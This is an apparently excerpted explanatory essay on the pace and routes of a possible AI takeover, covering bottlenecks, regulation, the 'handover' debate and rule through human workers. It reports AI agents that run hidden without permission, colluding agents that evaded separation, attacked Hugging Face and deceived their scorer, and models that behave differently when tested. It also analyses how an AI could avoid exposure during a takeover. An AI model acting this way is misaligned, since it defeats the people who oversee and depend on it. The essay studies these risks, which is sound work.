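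Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for hospitals and insurers but weaker for the companies that build AI. An AI laboratory can start using its own model on the day training ends, without needing a sales team or a safety record, and it has a strong incentive to reorganise its work around the model. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is therefore compatible with a Census figure of 22 per cent. Slow adoption would delay AI's spread through the economy without necessarily delaying an intelligence explosion.

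Their forecast is also partly a recommendation. They expect people to keep supervising AI because poorly controlled systems are bad for business, and they want regulation to reinforce that. If companies gave up supervision to save time, they would remove one of the slow steps.

### Removing the last bottleneck

All these ceilings depend on there being tasks AI still can't do. In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth keeps accelerating once machines perform every task in production. If machines also perform every task in research, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice means the model stops applying. If the elasticity were exactly one, automating half of production and half of research could be enough to produce the same result.

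Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode in this way, but they find that it would take a long time. They simulated a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reached only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In a second simulation, which assumed that the entire economy would improve as computers have, incomes became infinite around 2060. Even then, growth exploded only when the last weak links disappeared.

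The blogger Bayesian Investor expects the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year in 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger argues that once production no longer needs human labour, it doesn't matter how badly other inputs substitute for it. On this account, the disagreement is almost entirely about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger says around 2030, while Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The blogger regards the remaining problems with robots as ordinary hardware engineering, but the wear and breakdowns in factory trials suggest that solving them could still take many years.

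In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) instead criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks together, in a fixed pattern. He argues that investors would direct research at the bottleneck because that would be the most profitable. He also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. He admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

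This incentive can be strong, as in the economy of software and care. After the first leap in software, another tenfold improvement in software would raise output by 9 per cent, while an invention that doubled carers' productivity would raise it by 83 per cent. In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) adds that inventors might also find substitutes for what the slow sector produces, though he concedes that code can't literally replace a house.

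High prices give people a reason to look for a solution, but they don't guarantee that one exists. Ramani and Wang point to health care and education, which have grown steadily more expensive relative to televisions and food. Anyone who made them much cheaper to provide would have become very rich, but nobody has managed it in decades. Optimists can answer that every earlier attempt had to work around the need for human attention and skill, which AI might supply directly. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that AI can supply them, which is still in dispute.

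"Full automation" can sound like a matter of better robots, but it would have to cover at least the following:

- All the physical work of making, moving and repairing things, including the rare and awkward repairs.
- The supply of every input, from transformer steel to chips.
- Research, including the laboratory work and field trials that tell researchers whether an idea is right.
- Decisions about what to make, how to judge the result and when to stop.
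- Any approval that somebody outside the process can withhold.

A machine economy would not have to provide everything that people value. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may stay human for decades. A machine economy could do without some of it, such as running a kindergarten or playing professional sport, but it would still need to rewire renovated buildings.

Even a brief human check can greatly reduce the speed-up from AI. If AI does a 100-day job 100 times faster, it finishes in a day. If a person must still spend one day approving the result, the job takes about two days, which halves the speed-up. Competition would constantly push companies to drop the check.

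### Discovery without experiments

Research is also a chain of steps. Ramani and Wang describe a project in which one person summarises papers and another pipettes fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarises the papers instantly, the project can't finish until the pipetting is done.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He was answering people who expected a superintelligence to find a cure soon after it appeared. In his view, thinking is only one part of science, and perhaps a small one. Researchers also need new observations, and these take time because cells need a certain time to divide and animals need a certain time to grow old, no matter how intelligent the researcher is. On this argument, an AI that had read every existing paper on ageing would mostly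 learn which experiments to run next.

Critics of takeover scenarios have applied the same reasoning to weapons and factories. They note that the number of academic papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without scientific progress clearly speeding up, which suggests that something other than the number of thinkers mainly limits progress. In many fields, the limit seems to be the quality of the data that instruments can collect. New technology also needs precise manufacturing and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and one American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. Even an AI indifferent to safety would have reason to test an unfamiliar weapon before relying on it, since a failed attack would alert its opponents.

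The hundredfold rise in papers is weak evidence, because researchers may be putting less in each paper and discoveries may have become harder. The F-35 is also a doubtful guide, because much of those 15 years went on budgets, contracts and changes of plan. Defenders of the fast scenarios compare a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who completes a video game as quickly as possible. Even without cheats, a speedrunner finishes far sooner than a good ordinary player by wasting no moves. The defenders argue that intelligence and experiment can partly replace each other, so a mind far above the human level might need far fewer tests.

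Simulation is the most obvious way to need fewer experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold does replace some of them, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence in minutes or hours, when a laboratory might need months or years to determine it. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, and most other questions have no comparable archive. More generally, Kelly argues that simulations run faster than reality only because they leave something out. Someone then has to check, at real-world speed, whether the missing part mattered.

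AI could also run many experiments at once. Suppose a researcher is looking for the one design in 1,000 that works, and each round of tests takes a month. Testing half the remaining designs together in each round would find it in about ten months, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 to about one. Testing all 1,000 separately at the same time would take one month but require 1,000 sets of equipment, so the limit would become laboratories instead of time. This method also works only if the right design is already on the list. When researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next, running many at once saves little time.

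Laboratory results from 2025 illustrate how experiments can remain a slow step even when AI proposes hypotheses quickly. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same conclusion, which it had not yet published. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because earlier work by the team contained part of the answer. More importantly, the experiments that confirmed the idea were already complete. If the AI had made its suggestion ten years earlier, it might have spared the team several wrong turns, but somebody would still have had to run those experiments.

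Drug development shows the same division. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a molecule against it, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, much faster than usual. Testing it in people took longer than designing it. In 2025 the company published results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients, and larger trials were still needed. If a typical drug needs four years of discovery and eight of trials and review, cutting discovery to 18 months makes the whole process only about a quarter faster. Cowen argues that ten times as many good ideas for drugs would not produce ten times as many medicines while approval remained the constraint.

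AI might also shorten the trials by choosing patients more likely to respond or by finding early signs that a drug is working. Mathematics and much of computer science have no such slow step, because a machine can check an answer almost as soon as it has one. The charge of thinkism is therefore a much better objection to rapid progress in medicine or materials than to rapid progress in software, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

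### The nanotechnology route

Some people who expect a sudden takeover think AI could skip the slow work of building robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlined the best-known version of this scenario in 2022. A superintelligence designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories, and persuades or pays someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The proteins form a primitive microscopic factory that builds better machines, which eventually copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air.

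If such machines existed, most of the limits on industrial growth would no longer matter. The machines would not need precision gearboxes or have to wait for transformers to be delivered. One gram of them, doubling every day, would weigh a million tonnes after 40 days, so nearly all the difficulty lies in making the first gram.

Living cells prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves. Researchers have argued for decades about whether engineers could design machines that also build whatever the engineers want. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, proposed devices that would assemble products by placing molecules precisely. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that the tools for holding atoms would be too bulky for so small a space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his devices, like the cell's protein-making machinery, needed no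 such tools. Smalley replied that this machinery works in water, which limits what it can make. A protein-based design would be the easiest to start with, since laboratories can already make proteins to order, but it would have to overcome the limit Smalley described before it could replace steel and silicon.

Critics of takeover scenarios give more weight to the fact that nobody knows how to design a machine of this kind. Learning how would probably take years of laboratory work, because errors in the theory would show up only when the parts failed to fit together. Predicting the shape of one protein, as AlphaFold does, is much easier than predicting how thousands of different parts will behave together.

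Believers reply that AI needs only one of several routes to a decisive advantage to succeed. These include nanotechnology, fusion, bioengineering and others that nobody has thought of. Suppose there are five routes, and in each there is a 10 per cent chance that superhuman thought could replace most of the experiments. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because the same obstacle could block all five. For example, if matter is hard to predict without testing, that would be a problem in both bioengineering and fusion.

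The two sides disagree less about timing than their tone suggests. One defender of the fast scenarios expects swarms of tiny machines between a day and five years after AI reaches roughly human level, and supposes that a sceptic might say three to ten years. A takeover within months requires the lower part of the first range, which is possible only if thought replaces nearly all the experiments and the early prototypes work almost at once. If the prototypes took longer, the AI would have to keep ordering parts and running tests in laboratories with human staff, who might ask what the work was for.

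## Laws, permits and consent

A laboratory that runs tests for an AI can lose its licence, and a robot factory needs planning permission before construction starts. Governments can therefore slow a transfer of power to AI even while AI research continues. The length of the delay depends on who has the right to refuse permission and how quickly a government that wants to move faster could remove that right.

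### Building and connecting

An American data centre usually needs zoning approval from a city or county, an air permit if it has its own generators, and a connection from the local utility. Failing to get any one of them can stop a project. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025.

Pauses on grid connections can last for years. From late 2021, Ireland in effect closed the Dublin area to new data centres because the grid there was short of capacity. The pause covered only this one region of Ireland and lasted about four years, until December 2025, when the regulator let data centres apply again if they brought enough generation or storage to cover their own demand.

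Texas instead sets conditions for connecting to the grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new users that draw 75 megawatts or more. They must pay for a study before they connect and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. The grid operator can also cut off the newer ones in an emergency. For anyone worried about AI, people's ability to cut the power may be more useful than a long wait to connect, but a developer that builds its own gas power station avoids both.

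Developers can also move, or start operating before they have a permit. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer went on planning to build it outside the city limits. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county granted an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The company argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. That same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to offer federal land for them. Cities and counties kept their powers under the order, but a developer on federal land needs their approval less. A local refusal can delay one site by years, but it slows overall construction only if enough places refuse at once.

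### Approval, licences and liability

Regulators can also stop a machine that already works. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

In medicine, a product needs approval and the person using it needs a licence. Zvi's *AI #175* quotes a July 2026 announcement of what it called the first clinical AI platform cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The platform's agents can adjust medication and order laboratory tests, but a physician has to oversee them. The licence requirement keeps a person involved even after AI can do the work. Legislatures decide how long this requirement lasts, and American states disagree. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, while in January 2026, Utah began a trial in which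 an AI renews some prescriptions by itself.

Governments can greatly shorten approval in an emergency. The FDA took three weeks to authorise the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020. But the trial behind that decision needed months of data from tens of thousands of volunteers, and officials could not shorten the time it took for some of them to catch the virus.

Liability works through courts and insurers. A company that expects to pay for the damage its AI does will move more carefully, and an insurer can refuse to cover the company. Congress has reduced this pressure before, by capping the liability of nuclear power operators in 1957 and by shielding the makers of emergency medicines from most lawsuits in 2005. Liability is also a poor defence against a takeover, because a court couldn't collect damages from whoever had replaced the government.

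Most of these rules apply when a company sells a product or uses it on the public. An AI used only inside the company that built it needs no medical licence or driving permit, so product law does little to slow the research that might produce a superintelligence.

### Ownership

An AI that could own property and sign contracts could buy factories and hire people openly, which is roughly the peaceful takeover that some accelerationists hope for. Legislatures and courts would have to grant it those rights, and American ones have recently moved the other way. Idaho barred the recognition of AI as a legal person in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every company director to be a natural person, though its legislature could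 end that requirement by amending one sentence.

AI might not need any change in the law to take control of commerce, because it can run a company that it doesn't own. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* describes how this could happen. The essay is by Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in 2026 to work on policy, and it gives his own views, not the company's. He imagines a business whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, all better than competitors whose staff work alongside AI. If people only slow the business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. If this happened across the world economy, it could end human control of commerce.

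The shareholders in Ball's example would still have the right to dismiss the AI, but that right would be useful only while people remembered how to run the company without the AI.

### Who commands the weapons

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to enforce orders, and both can refuse. *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander's essay of October 2026, starts from the danger that AI could replace both groups. Whoever commanded the AI soldiers could then stage a coup alone. Alexander considers requiring several officials to approve each order, but he thinks they could form an oligarchy. He also considers letting a majority of voters approve military orders with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone would set this up. That leaves his weakest version of handover, in which the AI soldiers would refuse to take part in a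 coup.

He gives up on shared command too quickly. Three officials from rival institutions would find it harder to conspire than one official would to act alone, and adding a court or an opposition leader makes a conspiracy harder still. Shared command does slow decisions, which can be a serious drawback in war.

The current limits on military AI are mostly policy. A Pentagon directive requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a senior official can waive its review of new autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent. Congress can refuse money, and suppliers can in practice refuse their products, but only as long as the government is reluctant to force them to comply. According to Zvi's *AI #157*, the Pentagon was close in February 2026 to using one of two "extreme options" in its dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's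 models.

### Rules that only ask for reports

The best-known AI laws of the past two years do little to slow AI development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Incident reports can still lead to action if someone reads them in time, but Paul Christiano thinks risk assessment and governance would probably miss a loss of control until it was too late, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

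The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission gained powers to enforce those rules a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This gives the Commission a veto, but only over what a company offers in Europe. An American company that lost all its European customers could still use the model in California to build the next one.

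In June 2026, officials in Washington made Anthropic's Fable model unavailable, the fastest refusal of the year, although they had no dedicated law to work with. Zvi thinks the government acted on a misunderstanding, and says it set a precedent for using export controls on models, or for ordering a company to take one down at 90 minutes' notice. A customer sued to get access back, according to Zvi's *AI #174*, and Fable returned after a few weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for its own verdict. Zvi calls the system "fully ad hoc", which is a fair complaint from a company's point of view. The case matters for the question of speed because a government stopped the release of a leading model in an afternoon, though it did not stop Anthropic from developing others.

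### Public opinion

Most Americans would support slowing AI development. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Gallup found that spring that 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that superintelligence should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, and only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. A campaigning group may choose questions that suit its case, but Pew and Gallup don't have that motive. Zvi's roundup of July 2026 has newer data under the heading "People Really Hate AI", which suggests that opinion hasn't changed much since.

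Opposition in polls doesn't stop a technology by itself, since voters who dislike it may still care more about rents or taxes. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, ran for Congress in 2026, and a political fund backed by AI investors opposed him. He lost by 4 per cent in June, but many things decide a local election, and a narrow defeat is weak evidence of how voters see AI. Public opinion would probably matter more if people were voting on whether AI should govern.

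### The handover debate

Late in 2026 several writers began to argue about that question. Alexander, who rejects successionism, defends handover because it might serve human interests. His five versions range from "Kemalist AI", the democratic soldiers, through "President Claude", a "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman", to "God", the AI that people ask to arrange the world.

Alexander makes the case for an AI president by imagining the 2028 election. Four well-known politicians run against a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which can't lie, has no selfish goals and holds views closer to the reader's than any of its rivals do. Voters who reject it, he argues, must be objecting to what it is made of. He expects some people to refuse to accept the hypothetical, and he finds that too cynical. But they have good reason to refuse, because whether an AI has those qualities is the hardest question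 about it, and an election campaign is a bad way to find out. Alexander himself says future campaigns may use AI-optimised propaganda that frightens people into voting for psychopaths, and the same propaganda could persuade them to elect a bad AI.

The Parliament of Angels would give each citizen an AI representative. This is meant to address two problems. Elected representatives can be corrupt or out of touch, and voters who decide directly may lack the time to study a complicated bill. Alexander suggests that citizens could teach their AIs their political preferences through essays or a questionnaire.

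*AI 2040* puts handover at the end of a long programme. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automatic. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence waits until 2040. The proposal's authors stress that they are recommending this course, not predicting it. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary, gives the stages:

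| Period | What happens under the plan |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones |
| 2030–2035 | AI capabilities stay capped at the level of top human experts. By 2035 AI does about 85 per cent of work, and each American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year |
| 2035–2039 | The cap remains while researchers learn to train honest AI and to verify that it is honest |
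| From 2040 | Governments relax the cap, and control of infrastructure and armed forces passes to AI, provided it has proved safe |

Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that even this plan has a time limit, because a deal between rivals may not last. He notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in 2026. Inspectors could find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and a country that hid the rest might need somewhat more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. The plan therefore has to finish within a decade or two, which is still far slower than the takeovers accelerationists have in mind.

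Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the proposal to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. Zvi writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen.

In her essay of 11 November, Ruxandra Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to one. She doubts that people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want this future but saw no other, because he thought superintelligence was already unstoppable. It would be a mistake to count his resignation as consent.

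Five days later the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the argument to a larger audience. He warned on X that many people in AI believe humanity should hand over control of the world, or inevitably will, and that everyone thinking about AI needs to know the word "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes part of the post and reports Teslo's guess, again based on conversations, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view. She thinks the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies.

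Jack Despain Zhou argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that no procedure could produce valid consent. In his view, every person and every society is a coalition of wills in conflict, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. A permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. "I do not consent," he writes. His argument is strongest against the godlike AI and weaker against the Parliament of Angels, where the conflict would continue with machines doing the arguing.

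### What people at the companies replied

In a reply that Zvi quotes at length, Dario Amodei argues that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he says, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks this argument holds "word for word" against government by AI. He adds that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

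In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders. Critics also cite a 2023 company slide that mentioned a utopia ruled by "God in a box". Zvi finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements and doubts that the slide was Amodei's, but wonders what democratic control would amount to in practice.

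Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also denies that there is a consensus for handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI believes people can keep control if trustworthy AI systems monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Zvi agrees with Barak that this approach will fail at the current pace, and notes that Barak knows of no good way to limit it. Zvi concludes that most AI companies don't want a handover but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is equally doomed except not building superintelligence.

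### How long consent would take

Consent through existing institutions would take a very different time for each version:

| Version | Approval it would need in the United States | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Military budgets, and a law on which orders AI soldiers must refuse | Months for the law, years to build and test the soldiers |
| President Claude | A constitutional amendment, then a victory at the polls | At least one election cycle |
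| Parliament of Angels | None if the AIs only advise. An amendment if their votes replace those of Congress | Immediate as advice, many years as law |
| God | Agreement from every country it would govern | No procedure exists |

The Night Watchman shares its name with philosophers' term for a state that does little except keep order. Any AI that kept order would need police powers, so it would almost certainly need at least as much approval as the soldiers.

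The main obstacle to an AI president is the need for a constitutional amendment, because the US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it. The 13 smallest contain less than 5 per cent of the population. The fastest ratification took 100 days in 1971, when the states lowered the voting age to 18. Congress has sent the states two amendments since then, on equal rights for women and on representation for Washington, D.C., and neither has become part of the Constitution. Since the equal rights amendment has not succeeded, one allowing an AI president is unlikely to pass quickly.

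Slow procedures protect people less well when a decision can't be reversed. If a permanent handover has a 5 per cent chance of winning approval each year, the chance that it is approved within 20 years is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Alexander makes the same point about dictators, who need to succeed only once, while defenders of freedom have to win every time. The point applies equally to his own strongest version of the case. Voters could protect themselves by insisting on a term limit, provided people kept the means to enforce it.

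### Whether competition wears the limits down

Accelerationists reply that these barriers will fall because whoever keeps them will lose. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says that for decades, going along with the machine world has been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it. Small advantages do compound. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 25 per cent a year without human checks while the other keeps the checks and grows by 20 per cent, the first will be about 50 per cent larger after ten years.

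A law that binds both companies removes that advantage, so the reply is stronger for competition between countries or states than within them. Some evidence supports it there. Tucson's developer moved outside the city limits, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing in part that a patchwork of rules would weaken America against its rivals. Special zones with few regulations, like those in *AI 2027*, are another way to avoid such laws, and they can grow quickly. Shenzhen, in China, has gone from a collection of small towns to a city of more than 17 million since it became a special economic zone in 1980.

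But a zone lasts only as long as its host government wants it. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let investors create largely self-governing zones. It repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Investors in the best known zone, Próspera, responded with a claim for nearly $11 billion. Closing a zone can therefore be expensive, but the claim hasn't restored Próspera's legal basis. Shenzhen took decades to develop, and the Communist Party never gave up control of it.

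Legislators have also resisted the pressure to compete. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned about competition from China. A year later, the withdrawal of Fable temporarily took a leading American model off the market during the race.

Emergency powers could speed up an AI takeover or help stop one. A president who feared losing a war could waive permits, take over factories and put AI in command of weapons within days, and the machines might be in place before a court or legislature objected. A president who feared the AI could use similar powers to shut down its data centres. Presidents would be more likely to speed up deployment when a rival seemed close behind, and to shut the AI down after a serious accident. In both cases a few officials would decide, so an AI trying to take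 over quickly would have to persuade only them.

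## Taking control while still depending on people

Most physical objections to a fast takeover concern work that machines can't yet do, such as mending power lines and winding transformers. But rulers have never had to do such work themselves. In the early twentieth century, Britain governed about 300 million people in India with an elite civil service of little more than 1,000, because Indian clerks, soldiers and railway workers did nearly everything else. An AI might rule in a similar way if it had money, influence or authority over people who already know how to do the work, and it could build robots later.

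Paul Christiano has warned of this kind of takeover. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he saw a high risk of one within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). BetaKit gives the example of AI overpowering governments and making decisions that humans used to make, neither of which requires a robot factory. Christiano also argued in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that a system that had learned everything inside a data centre could still be too capable for humans to control.

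### Governing through human workers

The argument has four steps:

1. Companies, governments and armies already direct the people who do the world's physical work.
2. Those people act because someone pays them, persuades them, frightens them or has the authority to give them orders.
3. An AI far better than people at business, politics and persuasion could acquire the same means of influence.
4. It could then direct physical work through people long before robots could replace them.

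Money may be the smallest obstacle. If an AI needed 30 million people, in line with Timothy B. Lee's guess of tens of millions, paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost $900 billion, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Employers already pay these people out of revenue, so an AI that controlled the employers would only have to keep them in business.

Owners might also give AI that control, because competition rewards companies that let it make their decisions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that AI needs only objectives that differ from people's to end up in charge, not consciousness or hostility.

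Ajeya Cotra describes a less voluntary route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). It starts with AI agents that keep running inside an AI company without permission. Unaware of them, the staff go on supplying chips and developing better models, some of which join the hidden group. As the company delegates more of its work, the group gains control of the company and of later AI systems. Governments and armies may depend on those systems by then, which would put hard power within the group's reach. Throughout, people do the physical work because they think they are running their own business. In August 2026, Cotra thought AI would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She called the rest plausible and gave no date for it.

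This account assumes that a small loss of control would grow. Zvi finds this believable but suspects many people don't, and he lists several ways the growth could stop. Agents that had secured the rewards they wanted might not care about anything further, or might decide that continuing was too risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still afford to fix it, though Christiano worries that a company might be unable to bear the cost of undoing the damage.

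People might also disagree about what was happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said an AI acting against a government could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If the government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company. Soldiers and engineers would face the same uncertainty when deciding whose orders to obey.

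### What the physical limits still prevent

The possibility of ruling through people weakens the physical objections to a loss of control, but not the same objections to extinction:

| Objection | Against loss of control | Against extinction or full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are clumsy and break down | Weak, because people can do the work | Strong until robots can do all of it |
| Factories, chips and power stations take years to build | Weak if the existing ones are enough | Strong, because machines need replacements for everything that wears out |
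| New technology needs slow experiments | Strong only if the takeover depends on new technology | Strong, because nobody has yet built a self-sufficient machine economy |
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Fairly strong, because AI has little authority where nobody uses it | Strong for the same reason |

An AI that killed its workers would soon lose its power supply. People who expect a takeover to be both fast and lethal therefore tend to assume that superintelligence makes logistics easy, for example by inventing machines that build what they need from local materials. Some AI safety researchers and their critics think this assumption explains much of their disagreement about speed. If it is wrong, even a sufficiently clever AI has to accumulate chips, robots and supplies before it can strike, and each step could expose it. If it needed ten such steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposing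 it, its chance of completing all ten unnoticed would be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Moderately good monitoring could therefore greatly hinder an AI that depends on long supply chains, provided that people act on what they find.

Defenders of the fast scenarios reply that an AI could survive a collapse without taking over the whole economy. A few robots might salvage chips and solar panels, repair one another and slowly rebuild. They wouldn't have to copy today's chip industry, which companies have designed to be cheap rather than simple. They could use slower methods that no business would pay for. Sceptics answer that power grids would fail within days and that today's robots depend on spare parts from a working civilisation. One guesses that recovery would take at least 300 years. Nobody has tested either claim. Even if the defenders are right, an AI that plans well would have little reason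 to take that risk when it could wait for people to build the robots.

### Workers who can refuse

Dependence also gives people bargaining power. Lee hopes workers wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. Only some of them would have to refuse. Suppose an AI relies on 20 separate crews, from miners to grid engineers, and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying at work during a crisis. The chance that all 20 stay is only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰).

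Spare capacity removes most of this leverage. With two independent crews for every job, the chance that at least one crew keeps each job going rises to about 95 per cent. An AI could also pay essential workers generously, store spare parts or set one group against another, as human rulers have done. British rule in India depended on Indian cooperation. Gandhi's supporters began withdrawing theirs in 1920, but India became independent only in 1947.

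People also can't refuse to work for an AI unless they know they are working for one. In Cotra's scenario, a grid engineer would get a normal salary from a normal company. The AI's route to power there relies on their not knowing this, so the people best placed to stop it might see no reason to try.

Even when workers know whom they serve, much of their leverage depends on which side can hold out longer. If data centres have enough fuel and spare parts for three months, but cities run short of food a week after AI stops managing deliveries, people will have to give in first. Workers therefore have more leverage if hospitals, food suppliers and power companies can operate without AI.

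### Why an AI might keep people

An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive. In an extract from his 2026 book, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock goes further and argues that people and machines have little to fight over. Humans live in a thin, wet layer on the Earth's surface, while AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space, where energy and room are practically unlimited. On Earth, people already build power stations for AI, make its chips and mine its rare earths, and some neglect their families to improve it, so an AI that wanted servants would have little to gain by changing the arrangement.

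Stock's point about incentives is that as long as human labour is cheap and useful, even a selfish AI would lose by destroying it. This doesn't depend on calling people "servants". The word is misleading, since people who build data centres to make money or cure diseases can stop when the work no longer suits them.

That protection lasts only while people remain useful, and it doesn't guarantee them good treatment, just as being useful to farmers doesn't guarantee it for cattle. Stock himself describes how an AI that had tired of humanity could get rid of it. The AI would wait 100 years while people and machines filled factories and homes with robots and handed over commerce, transport and navigation. Then it would switch itself off, leaving people who had forgotten how to run the world without it. Stock doesn't expect this and presents it partly to show how strange an AI's motives would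 have to be. But the story depends on a believable change, in which people come to depend on AI as it stops needing them.

### Copies of one model and rivals from different firms

If many AI systems take part in a takeover, they have to cooperate. Copies of one model have an advantage because they share the same training and can often predict one another's behaviour, but they don't necessarily share the same goals. If training has taught a model to seek a high score on its own task, two copies have different goals because each pursues its own score. Copies also receive different instructions and build up different memories, which can make their goals diverge further.

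They can nevertheless cooperate on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, adds that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

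The agents mostly wanted to deceive the automated system that scored their work, so the incident is weak evidence that they would have cooperated to gain power. It also provides no evidence about rivals from different firms, because one OpenAI model did most of the work and another did about 5 per cent. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compare the incident to the course a takeover attempt would follow, but note that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

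Similarity between copies could also help people catch a conspiracy. If 1,000 unrelated agents each had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a plot, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none did. Copies that all behaved alike would either nearly all report it or nearly all keep quiet, so testing a few could reveal what the rest would do. However, Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour. A copy might therefore report a plot in a test but keep quiet about a real one.

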